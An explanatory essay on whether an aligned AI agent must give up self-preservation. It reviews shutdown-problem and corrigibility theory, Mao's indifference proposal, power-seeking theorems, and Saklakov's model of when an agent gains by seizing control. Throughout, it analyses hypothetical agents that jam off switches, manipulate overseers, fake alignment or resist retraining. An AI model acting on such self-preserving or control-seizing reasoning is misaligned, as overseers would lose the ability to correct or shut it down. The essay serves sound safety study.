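# Can It Be Proved That an Aligned Agent Must Give Up Self-Preservation?

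## What would a proof of conflict between self-preservation and alignment have to show?

Self-preservation is behaviour by which an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps itself running, and alignment is the fit between what the system does and what the people it serves want from it. Several researchers have argued that the two conflict, and some have tried to prove it mathematically. The strongest version of the claim is that an AI system can be aligned only if it gives up self-preservation altogether. Mao (2026) defends a claim of this kind in *Existential Indifference* for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Other researchers have proved weaker results, or have described agents that both protect themselves and serve people well. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the terms are defined.

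Suppose a robot is on its way to fetch coffee when its owner notices something wrong with it and reaches for a remote off switch. The robot can see this coming and could jam the signal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained its incentive to do so in a line quoted in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has this incentive even if it doesn't fear anything or value its own existence, because shutting down would prevent it from completing its task.

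### The agent and its choices

The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions based on their expected results. Its owner is the principal, the person or group entitled to direct, correct and shut down the agent. In most of the proofs, the agent has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, such as 1 for hot coffee delivered and 0 for no coffee. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

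Suppose the owner will press the switch with probability 0.3 if the robot walks on. Jamming the signal rules out a press, but it takes so long that the coffee arrives lukewarm and is worth only 0.9. Walking on has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and jamming has 0.9, so the robot jams the signal.

The usual mathematical model of such choices is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The robot's states might be "on the pavement", "at the counter" and "off", and walking on might lead from the pavement to the counter with probability 0.7 and to "off" with probability 0.3. A policy is a rule that fixes the action for each state, such as "on the pavement, jam; at the counter, order". A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions, here from setting out to delivery or shutdown. A lottery is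 a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for shutdown. Thornley uses lotteries over trajectories, and the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so a robot that wrongly thinks its switch is broken will act on that belief.

### Survival as an end and as a means

The coffee robot's self-preservation is instrumental because it acts to keep running in order to serve another goal. An agent with terminal self-preservation values its continued operation for its own sake. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, distinguishes the two by what an agent might maximise. A terminal agent maximises the expected number of time steps on which it is alive, with later steps counting for less. An instrumental agent maximises the expected sum of rewards, discounted in the same way, so survival matters only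 as far as it brings reward. A terminal robot would jam the signal even after delivering the coffee, when it had nothing left to do. Before that point the two robots might behave identically, and Altman argues that in most environments an observer could not tell them apart from their behaviour.

Either kind could occur in practice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), held that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would often still care about it as a means to their other goals. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals favour the same means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers might also give an agent the goal of self-preservation on purpose, perhaps because they want a more human-like companion. A third definition, in *SurvAIval* (2026), ignores motive and counts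 as self-preservation anything an agent does to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining.

A proof about one of these need not apply to the others. Mao asks for an agent that meets a condition: if two states of the world differ only in whether the agent is running, its utility must differ between them by exactly as much as the achievement of its goal does. This removes terminal self-preservation but not the instrumental kind. In Mao's example, an AI devoted to preserving human knowledge may resist a shutdown it judges unjustified, because it can serve its goal better if it keeps running. Mao proposes a separate constraint to block such reasoning but concedes that a capable system might find a way around it.

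### Three meanings of alignment

An agent has value alignment if it ranks outcomes as the principal's real interests rank them. Corrigibility is about how the agent treats attempts to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
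2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They also study a smaller problem with a single shutdown button, and set five requirements for the agent's utility function. It must make the agent want to shut down after the button is pressed, give it no reason to prevent a press, and give it no reason to cause one. It must also ensure that any successors the agent builds obey the button, and otherwise lead the agent to pursue its normal task.

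Thornley's shutdown problem is to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. An agent that meets the first two conditions is shutdownable, which requires less than corrigibility. The third condition matters because developers who can make an agent shutdownable only by making it useless may prefer to build a useful one that resists shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since an agent about to do great harm might do well to ask for its own shutdown.

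An agent can be aligned in one of these senses and fail in another. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) describe a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. If the owner instead hit an off switch by mistake at full speed on a motorway, a car with value alignment would keep driving until it could stop safely, and so would disobey a shutdown order. Milli and colleagues prove, for a simple model of repeated orders, that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human always gives the best order. That robot has an accurate model of the human, but a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about disobeys more than it should. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues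 (2026) conclude that operators should sometimes reject a machine's refusal.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an example of the opposite case, an obedient agent with a bad goal. The human's utility is −2 if the assistant carries out its plan and −1 if it shuts down, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits for permission, tells the truth and leaves the off switch alone. Once the human approves the plan, the assistant carries it out, which leaves the human worse off than shutting down would have. Nayebi also gives the reverse case, in which the plan brings the human a small gain and shutdown brings nothing. There the assistant disables the switch and acts at once, so the human gains but loses control.

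*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds two conditions to obedience. The human must be vigilant, which means requesting shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed would be worse. The agent must be cautious, which means that shutting it down leaves the human no worse off than a neutral baseline. An obedient, cautious agent that keeps its human vigilant never has negative expected value for that human. Nayebi's first example breaks both conditions, because the human never objects and shutdown itself leaves the human worse off.

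Obedience also protects against a harm that good values alone do not prevent. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It has also worked out the user's values, and it shuts down whenever they call for it. This goes well until the user comes to care about being in charge for its own sake. If the chatbot carries on as before, the user would then be better off without it.

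### The parts of a proof

A proof of conflict needs four kinds of premises. The first describes the environment, for example that it contains an off switch the agent can interfere with. Thornley mentions MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which almost certainly has no representation of people shutting it down and could not stop them, so it is shutdownable whatever its goals are. The second kind describes the agent's rationality, usually by assuming that it maximises expected utility. The other two kinds define what alignment requires and what self-preservation is. From these premises, the proof derives that the agent does, or has an incentive to do, something that alignment forbids, so the premises cannot all be true.

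The first theorem of Soares and colleagues is a small specimen. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. Its utility is that of its normal task if nobody presses, and a fixed amount c for shutting down if somebody does. Now add a manipulative action that costs the agent an amount χ of task utility and raises the probability of no press by δ. Write p for the probability of no press without manipulation, and v for what the task is worth with it. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever

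δ × (v − c) > p × χ.

For the coffee robot, δ is 0.3, v is 0.9, p is 0.7 and χ is 0.1, so it jams the signal for any c below about 0.67. Alignment here forbids any incentive to prevent a press, so a robot with such a low c is not aligned. The conflict comes from the value of c, a number in the utility function that the designers can change. If they set it to 1, the most the coffee could ever bring, the incentive disappears.

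A proof that several premises contradict each other does not show which one to drop. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five button requirements across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent receives zero reward forever once it shuts down, and it can overwrite its own rewards with a higher constant. The environments also contain catastrophes that people dread but the agent's reward function scores as positive. This last premise assumes that the agent's goal is faulty, so the theorem does not cover an agent that already ranks outcomes as its principal does. Nayebi avoids the contradiction by replacing the single reward function with five ranked ones, with deference to the human first and the task last.

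Sometimes a proof's conclusion follows almost entirely from one premise. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns a reward r and faces a probability p of shutdown at every step, and that can permanently seize control for a one-time penalty C. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, cooperating is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and seizing control is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, these are about 50r and 99r − C, so seizing control is worth more if C is less than about 49r. Saklakov then represents an aligned agent as one for which C is effectively infinite, and the theorem that aligned agents do not confront people follows immediately.

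The aligned agent in this model still earns r for each step it runs, so it still has a reason to keep running. It doesn't fight to survive because it would lose more by fighting than it would gain. A proof that alignment requires giving up self-preservation, and not merely ranking it below other things, has to rule out agents like this one.

### Every agent, most goals, some situation

A proof that an aligned agent must give up self-preservation would have to cover every aligned agent. The theorem of Soares and colleagues covers only situations where the agent loses little enough by manipulation and places little value on shutdown. A result by Turner and colleagues covers most goals, but not all. *SurvAIval* summarizes it as showing that most reward functions make it optimal on average to avoid shutdown where shutdown is a terminal state.

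A result about most goals cannot prove that every aligned agent must give up self-preservation. A single aligned agent that preserves itself would refute that claim, however rare such agents were. Designers also do not choose goals at random, and the goals that suit people may be among the exceptions. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals at once. Staying switched on may help with one of them but serve the whole set badly if the set includes respect for human preferences.

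Showing that a self-preserving agent would resist shutdown in one situation can be enough to prove a conflict, depending on how strict alignment is. If alignment means never resisting shutdown, any possible situation will do, but the proof has to find one for every self-preserving agent, including one that values its survival a little and obedience far more. If alignment allows exceptions, the agent has to resist in a situation where it ought to shut down. Thorstad ties the shutdown problem to stated circumstances because the right response to a shutdown request may differ between them.

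The claim that every aligned agent must give up self-preservation fails if alignment means value alignment and self-preservation is defined by behaviour, since the car on the motorway keeps itself running for its owner's sake. The claim is more likely to be provable if alignment means corrigibility, where Thornley's theorems connect an agent's preferences to whether it interferes with the shutdown button. Terminal self-preservation is harder to classify. If an agent gives its own survival a weight that its principal does not, its ranking of outcomes already differs from the principal's, even if it never resists an order.

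## Must an aligned agent place no value on its own survival?

A few lines of algebra show how an agent that values its own survival can make a wrong decision. The proof below is only an illustration, kept as simple as possible.

Let V be the value of an outcome to the principal. The agent scores an outcome at V if it has shut down and at V + w if it is still running, where w > 0 is how much it values survival for its own sake. The principal asks the agent to shut down, and the agent can accept or refuse. The principal's gain from shutdown, d, is V with the agent off minus V with the agent running.

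The principal benefits from shutdown whenever d is above 0. The agent prefers shutdown only when

V (off) > V (running) + w, which means d > w.

An agent that values its own survival at w refuses a shutdown that would benefit its principal by d whenever d is between 0 and w. For example, suppose w = 5 and the principal gets 10 if the agent keeps running and 13 if it shuts down, so d = 3. The agent values running at 15 and shutdown at 13, so it keeps running, which leaves the principal 3 worse off. A smaller w makes such mistakes rarer, but an agent with w = 0.1 still makes one when d = 0.05. If w is negative, the agent makes the opposite mistake and accepts some shutdowns that hurt the principal, so only w = 0 avoids both mistakes.

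The proof has three main premises:

- V gives the agent's survival no value of its own.
- Alignment means choosing correctly in every situation.
- The situations include one where d lies between 0 and w.

It also assumes that the agent can refuse, and that it trades its survival against V at a fixed rate. The conclusion can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

### Dropping the premises

Some principals care whether their agent survives. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an essay on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, mentions a machine that avoids damage because its owner would be unhappy about paying for repairs. That owner cares about money, which V already covers, so w should still be 0. But a family might be attached to an old household robot and want to keep it even though a newer one would do everything better.

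Let h be what the robot's survival is worth to the family for its own sake, and let d now be their gain from shutdown before subtracting h. The family is better off with shutdown only if d is above h, and the robot accepts only if d is above w. These conditions match for every d only if w = h. With h = 5 and d = 3, shutdown leaves the family worse off by 2, but a robot with w = 0 would still prefer it. So the proof shows that an aligned agent must give its survival the same weight as its principal does. That weight is zero for many principals, but it doesn't have to be, and it can change. If the family loses interest in the robot, h falls to 0, and a robot that still has w = 5 is no longer aligned.

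Suppose instead that alignment allows some mistakes. The principal loses at most w from any one mistake. If d is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100, an agent with w = 5 chooses wrongly 2.5% of the time and the average loss is about 0.06 per decision, which many principals would accept.

The loss is harder to bound when the agent makes many decisions in a row. An agent might value each step of its survival at only 0.05, but with a discount factor of 0.99 an endless run of such steps is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly a small error in a reward function can turn out over many steps. Their agent moves between three states:

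- A waiting state pays nothing, and an attempt to leave it succeeds only with a small probability ε.
- An intermediate state costs 1 per step.
- A goal state pays a large reward M and then sends the agent back to the waiting state.

The best policy passes through the intermediate state without stopping. A faulty reward function might give M/20 there because the state is a means to the goal. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, staying there forever yields 1 per step under this function, while pursuing the goal yields about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible, compared with about 0.19 for the best policy.

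Their theorem applies only to this three-state example, in which the error is a reward for a means to a goal, not for survival. Marklund and colleagues do describe informally how such an error could create a survival motive. If the human's goal is for the agent to shut down, a learned reward function might reward steps towards shutdown. The agent could then stay on to keep collecting those rewards.

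The conclusion also fails if d never falls between 0 and w. If the principal's gains from shutdown always come in multiples of 10, an agent with w = 5 makes no mistakes. An agent that, like MuZero, has no way to interfere with its shutdown also makes no mistakes. With w = 5, it still ranks outcomes wrongly, but it cannot act on the ranking.

The claim that an aligned agent must place no value on its survival depends on the assumption of a fixed rate of exchange. An agent could instead rank outcomes by V alone and use its own survival only to break ties. It would value survival for its own sake, yet it would accept shutdown whenever d is above 0, however small. No positive w describes this agent, and it chooses correctly in every situation, so it is a counterexample to the claim. A stricter principal might still object, because the agent would refuse a shutdown order when d is exactly 0.

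### Mao's definition of indifference

Russell proposed something close to w = 0 in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), writing that a machine built to serve human values should have "no innate desire to protect itself". This was one of three principles for building safe machines, and Russell did not try to prove that no other design could work. Mao makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence can be aligned only if it places no value on its own survival, a condition Mao calls Existential Indifference.

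In Mao's condition, U is the agent's utility and G measures how far the agent has achieved its terminal goal. For every pair of states s and s' that differ only in whether the agent is operating,

U(s) − U(s') = G(s) − G(s').

In the illustrative proof, U is V + w when the agent is running and V when it isn't. If G is the same as V, the left side of the condition exceeds the right by w whenever s is the state with the agent running, so the condition holds only if w = 0.

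But Mao gives no rule for deciding what belongs in G. An agent that values survival for its own sake has survival among its terminal goals, so its G could be V + w, which makes the two sides equal. If G is whatever the agent values for its own sake, then G and U are the same function and every agent satisfies the definition, even one that values only its own survival. The definition can exclude an agent only if G is set independently of what the agent values, for example as the goal its designers intended.

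Even with such a G, the definition does not exclude everything Mao wants to prevent. The states s and s' differ only in whether the agent is on, so the value of anything present in both cancels out. An agent that wants its stored weights (the numbers that encode its behaviour) never to change can therefore meet the definition, because its weights are the same in both states. It would still have a reason to resist retraining. Mao wants to prevent that too, and relies on other features of the design to do so. Four of these features come from clinical and philosophical accounts of the suicidal state of mind. Mao treats that state of mind as a structural template, separate from the suffering involved, and does not endorse it.

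### Survival as a means

An agent can meet Mao's condition and still have strong reasons to stay switched on. The coffee robot is such an agent. Russell uses it in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who suggest simply leaving self-preservation out of a machine's goals.

Mao's archive AI, which is devoted to preserving human knowledge, has been running for five years and knows a great deal about current research programmes. If it valued its survival, it might exaggerate its importance, withhold information that would make it easier to replace, and encourage people to depend on it. Mao argues that if it didn't value its survival, it would be open about its limitations and support a better successor.

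Suppose the agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it continues and 90 if its operators replace it. Its utility differs by the same 10 units. The agent is indifferent to survival in Mao's sense, because it values survival only for what it contributes to the goal, but it still has a reason worth 10 units to resist replacement. Mao accepts this consequence when the shutdown is unjustified.

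But the agent decides which shutdowns are unjustified, and it can misjudge them. Suppose a shutdown would benefit the principal by 3, but the agent overestimates its own usefulness by 5. It then refuses, because it calculates that shutdown would leave the principal worse off by 2. An agent with w = 5 and accurate estimates would behave identically at every value of d. Mao's definition rules out a built-in bias in favour of the agent's own operation but allows honest mistakes, and people may want to shut an agent down because its judgement is faulty.

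Instrumental self-preservation isn't inevitable either. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the task may be finished, another system may take over, or the goal itself may favour authorized interruption. The archive AI might accept every shutdown if its goals also gave enough weight to the decisions of the people who run the archive, an example of Thorstad's point about agents with several goals. The theorems on instrumental convergence address how many goals favour survival.

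### Constraints on the agent's reasoning

Mao's main remedy for instrumental self-preservation is a limit on planning, the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint. The agent may reason about which actions best serve its goal, but it may not treat its own continued existence as a subgoal. Mao makes this a structural ban because high enough stakes can outweigh a preference. Under the ban, the coffee robot could not form the plan "jam the signal so that I stay on".

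An agent forbidden to use self-preservation as a means could still form the plan "jam the signal so that nothing interrupts the delivery". Mao raises this objection and lists "task continuity", "resource availability" and "operational integrity" as descriptions the ban might not cover. One repair Mao suggests is to forbid the agent to use any means that varies with its own operation, whatever that means is called.

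That repair seems to forbid far too much. Almost every step in the robot's errand depends on the robot being on, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop it from charging its battery or looking before it crosses a road. A self-driving car could not take into account that switching off at full speed would leave nobody steering. A workable rule would have to separate ordinary upkeep from resistance to shutdown, and Mao does not provide one. Mao describes this problem as open, along with whether an agent that improves itself would keep the constraint.

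Mao also proposes rewarding the agent for each episode separately, so that it gains nothing from being present in later episodes. This would remove some long-term reasons to survive, but the coffee errand fits within a single episode, so the robot would still jam the signal. Another proposal is to reward the agent for being replaceable, which includes helping with its own shutdown. Mao wants shutdown to be the agent's best option when a better successor exists. But a bonus of 5 for shutting down works like w = −5, so the agent would also prefer shutdown when it leaves its principal up to 5 worse off.

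Suppose all this worked and the agent were indifferent to its own survival. If it could modify itself, something would have to keep it indifferent. An agent that valued its indifference would have a reason to resist any modification that might reduce it, so it would again be protecting part of itself. Mao calls this the Terminal Value Maintenance Paradox. The proposed solution is for the designers to build in the indifference and for outside monitors to watch for its erosion, so that the agent is indifferent without valuing its indifference. Mao compares this to a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature without valuing its sensitivity.

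An agent that doesn't care about its indifference has no reason to preserve it. If the archive AI designs its own successor, it might find that a successor that fights shutdown would preserve more knowledge. Only the constraint and the monitors could then stop it from building that successor. Nayebi instead makes deference to people one of the agent's values, and proves that for agents that create further agents, the probability of a safety violation stays bounded when the errors in learning and planning are bounded. Mao offers no comparable theorem for the constraint on self-reference.

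### What the text scores measure

Mao also tested whether language models can produce text that sounds indifferent to survival. Mao asked six model variants (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B) to describe their purpose, their commitment to being helpful and what they wanted to continue doing for users. The study scored 100 short answers from each variant, 600 in total, for talk about the model's own future, self-protective language, attachment to goals, and directness.

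One scoring method counted explicit phrases such as "I must continue". It found goal-attachment phrases in none of the 300 Claude texts, 8% of the Llama texts, 36% of the GPT-4o texts and 83% of the Mistral texts. The other method used a language model to measure how similar each text was to two sets of reference passages, one about accepting an ending and the other about looking forward to continued operation. On goal attachment, Claude's texts were slightly closer than GPT-4o's to the passages about continued operation, which reverses the order from the phrase counts. Mao attributes this to the similarity score picking up talk about purpose in general.

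Mao then fine-tuned another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 passages accepting impermanence. GPT-4o wrote most of them from scratch and adapted the rest from Montaigne's essays. As a control, Mao trained a second copy on 500 passages expressing a desire to persist and grow. The table gives average similarity scores for 100 texts from each version. Lower scores are closer to indifference in the first three rows, and higher scores are closer in the last row.

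| Measure | Before training | After "acceptance" passages | After "desire to persist" passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of its own future | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.746 |
| Self-protective language | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.648 |
| Attachment to goals | 0.952 | 0.711 | 0.818 |
| Directness | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.292 |

Training on the acceptance passages moved every score in the direction Mao predicted, and the changes were statistically significant. The control results are harder to interpret, because training on passages about wanting to persist also lowered the scores for goal attachment and self-protective language. The drop in goal attachment was more than half as large as the one from the acceptance passages. However, the control model used more explicit goal-attachment language as measured by the phrase count, and Mao concludes that the similarity score for goal attachment is imprecise.

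Another problem with the measure is that the reference passages for indifference and the training passages both drew on Montaigne and on GPT-4o text written to the same kind of prompt. Training a model on one set should therefore move it closer to the other. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can learn this style of writing, which is all Mao claims for it.

The scores are weak evidence of what a model would do if someone tried to shut it down. An agent with w = 5 could learn to write the same calm sentences as an agent with w = 0. Mao acknowledges this and calls the worrying case "suppressed teleological frustration", in which training has hidden a preference for survival without removing it. *SurvAIval* treats an agent's stated reasons as separate from its actions because the two can differ. Mao cites experiments in which other models interfered with shutdown but did not run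 one on the fine-tuned model. Even such an experiment would not show what the model values, because, as Altman argues, an agent that values survival as an end can behave the same way as one that values it as a means.

### Whether Mao derives necessity

A better measure of indifference would still not show whether alignment requires it. The closest Mao comes to a formal result is a corollary about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to avoid being modified, then pursues a different goal later. According to Mao's proof sketch, the system may do this because it values its own continued operation, or because it wants to achieve its goal and expects modification to get in the way. An agent with Existential Indifference lacks the first motive by definition. The corollary does not address the second, which Mao hopes to remove through the changes to the rewards.

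According to the corollary, an indifferent agent lacks one motive for deception. To prove that indifference is necessary for alignment, Mao would have to show that any aligned agent must be indifferent. Mao never gives such a proof and describes the condition as "argued" to be necessary, in the sense that an agent without it cannot have certain alignment properties.

The V + w proof does run in the required direction, but it needs premises that Mao does not state, and its conclusion is weaker. A superintelligent agent that traded its principal's interests for its own survival could be very dangerous, and Mao is right to treat this as a serious problem. But an agent that values its survival exactly as much as its principal values it, or only as a tie-breaker, does not make this trade.

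## When does self-preservation follow from an agent's other goals?

The coffee robot protects itself only so that it can complete its errand. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-driven systems in general would tend to protect themselves too. In a passage reproduced in *The Veto Variable*, he imagines a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, copies itself onto other machines and acquires resources, although nobody programmed it to do any of this. He called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

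In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argued that means such as self-preservation would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. He concluded from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

That inference can fail, because something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of wealth. A billion dollars would help its author, Gallow, with many goals, but trying to earn it would take too much time and probably fail. Whether guarding an off switch is worthwhile likewise depends on how likely a shutdown is and how much time and effort the guarding takes, as in the coffee robot's choice between 0.7 and 0.9.

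An agent's other goals can also count against resisting shutdown. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, compares this to refusing to rob a bank even when escape is certain. The coffee robot could have a second goal of leaving its owner's controls alone. If that goal lowers the value of jamming the signal by 0.3, to 0.6, and walking on is worth 0.7, the robot walks on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad adds that the argument that an agent will resist shutdown is hardest to make where it matters most. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent whose continued operation would cause one may have good reason to stop.

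A defender of the thesis can reply that a utility function may already include everything the agent cares about, properly weighed. If most such functions favoured survival, it would not matter that each combines several goals. The best-known theorem on the subject tries to prove roughly that most of them do favour survival.

### The theorem on optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where each state has a reward. It represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and whose reward it collects forever. That reward can be high or low, like any other state's. The paper's main result on shutdown concerns a perfectly patient agent, which maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, and this average depends only on where the agent ends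 up.

In a hypothetical example, a robot can either turn itself off for good or enter a hallway, where it can choose one of three rooms and then stay there forever. A perfectly patient robot compares the four end states and goes to the best one.

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 6 of these, the off state gets the 4 and the robot shuts down. In the other 18 the robot walks to a room, so it avoids shutdown in three quarters of the cases.

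The theorem counts "most reward functions" by taking any reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way, and comparing how many versions favour each outcome. The versions that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour ending up somewhere else. If the agent can reach at least two other states and stay in them, then for some reward functions, fewer versions favour shutdown.

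The proof pairs reward functions with each other. If an order gives the off state the highest reward, swapping that reward with the first room's makes the robot go to the first room instead. The same swap works with the other two rooms, so every order that favours shutdown has three partners that each favour a room.

The symmetry Turner and colleagues require is that one set of options "contains a copy" of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. For a perfectly patient agent, only the long-run endings have to match, but for less patient agents the whole paths have to match, including their timing, which fewer environments satisfy.

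Patience matters in the robot's case because it has to cross the hallway first. Let every state, including the hallway, get its reward from an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Averaged over time with discount factor γ, walking on is worth

(1 − γ) × hallway + γ × best room.

The hallway's reward averages 1/2, and the best of three rooms averages 3/4. The chance that the off state's reward falls below a given number between 0 and 1 equals that number, so the robot avoids shutdown with probability 1/2 + γ/4. A robot with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead and avoids shutdown with probability 50%. At γ = 0.5 the probability is 62.5%, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

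An agent that stays alive can have many more possible outcomes than one that dies. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding immediate death is usually optimal in the game, even though most of the reward functions they count look nothing like its score.

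They call this behaviour power-seeking, and measure a state's power by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For a perfectly patient robot with rewards drawn as above, the off state scores 1/2 and the hallway 3/4. However, the action that leads to more power isn't always the better one. In one of their small environments, the action with the higher power score (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal in only a third of cases, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

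### What the count leaves out

The robot's preference for staying on depends on all four end states drawing their rewards from the same distribution. Let the rooms still draw between 0 and 1, but let the off state draw between 0 and 3. Two thirds of the time its reward is above 1 and beats every room. In the remaining third it is the best of four equals one time in four. The patient robot therefore chooses shutdown with probability

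2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4,

which exactly reverses the earlier result.

The theorem still holds in this case. Any of the four end states could have had the wider range, and in three of the four arrangements the robot would usually stay on. But designers who want a robot to shut down will try to build the fourth. Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually aim for a good reward function. They add that a good one may be hard to specify, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

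The count also depends on how the model describes shutdown. Thorstad's 2024 paper replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. Replacing the robot's off state with nine such states gives twelve possible endings, three of which are rooms. If all twelve rewards come from the same distribution, a patient robot enters a room in a quarter of cases.

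Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. A sensible agent might value the nine states alike because they are much the same. The number of states would then be a poor guide to its choices, and the fact that shutdown is a single state would prove little. If the agent would instead prefer Dreamland, designers could solve the problem by building one. The natural response is that goals tend to distinguish between the things an agent can do while running but rarely between ways of being idle. That seems right, but it is a claim about goals that the theorem does not prove.

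### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. The agent, called Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, and Gallow spreads probabilities over all such assignments. Gallow concludes that nobody should think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her own survival.

This is compatible with the result for the robot. If the robot had only one room to go to, it would choose shutdown half the time. Even with three rooms, it is as likely to rank shutdown above any particular room as below it. The robot usually stays on because three of its four plans begin by entering the hallway. Gallow accepts this effect and describes it as a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. This bias often favours survival, but not when survival leads to only one outcome.

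Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which can favour shutdown because the results of staying on are usually harder to predict than those of being off. In one example, the robot can turn off, enter room A, or take a lift that stops at room B or room C at random. If the rewards are drawn independently between 0 and 1, the lift is the best option only 29% of the time, and each of the other two is best about 35% of the time. The lift is best less often because its value is an average of two rewards, which is rarely very high. In an online exchange with critics, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision, and asked critics of the random draw which distribution they would use instead.

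The remaining bias in Gallow's results is towards keeping one's present desires, which could lead an agent to resist retraining. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

One answer to Gallow doesn't use distributions. *The Veto Variable* points out that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever other goals the agent might have had. The agent therefore has an incentive to stay on, but the paper concedes that this isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

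Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partially defends convergence with an argument that relies less on the details of the environment. The paper models an agent that moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. The agent's utility function is random and not biased towards any outcome. Tarsney shows that power is a convergent goal under several definitions, more strongly under some than others, and counts self-preservation as one form of power-seeking.

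Some pairs of options cannot be ranked by how much power they give an agent. For example, a safe action might let an agent choose between two outcomes, while a risky action might give it a 50% chance of choosing among three others and a 50% chance of a breakdown. If the agent wants just one of these six outcomes and is indifferent to the rest, the risky action is better in four cases out of six. If it wants only to avoid one of the six, the safe action is never worse, and it is better when the outcome to avoid is the breakdown. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can say which action gives it more power.

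Whatever the agent's goal, an action that let it choose any of the six outcomes would be at least as good as both. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the thesis is more informative about a superintelligence that could take control than about an assistant deciding whether to finish an errand.

### When resistance is worth its cost

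In Saklakov's model, where an agent faces a probability p of shutdown at every step and can seize control for a penalty C, there is a threshold for patience as well as for cost. When C is zero, seizing control pays only if

γ > (1 − √p)/(1 − p).

The threshold for γ is about 0.91 when the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, and about 0.99 when it is 0.01%. The agent needs some patience even when C is zero, because it earns no reward on the step it spends seizing control. A less patient agent takes that step's reward and accepts the risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, an agent would give up as much as about 3.7 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk.

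Saklakov also argues that if people know the agent loses nothing by fighting, they do best to shut it down first, so peaceful cooperation is not a stable outcome. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, which makes fighting look better than it would be for an agent that might lose.

The theorem by Turner and colleagues does not support the claim Saklakov bases on it, that almost all reward functions lead a misaligned agent to prevent shutdown. "Most" in the theorem can mean as little as three quarters, as in the robot example, and counting reward functions does not measure how likely each one is.

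### Goals that come from training

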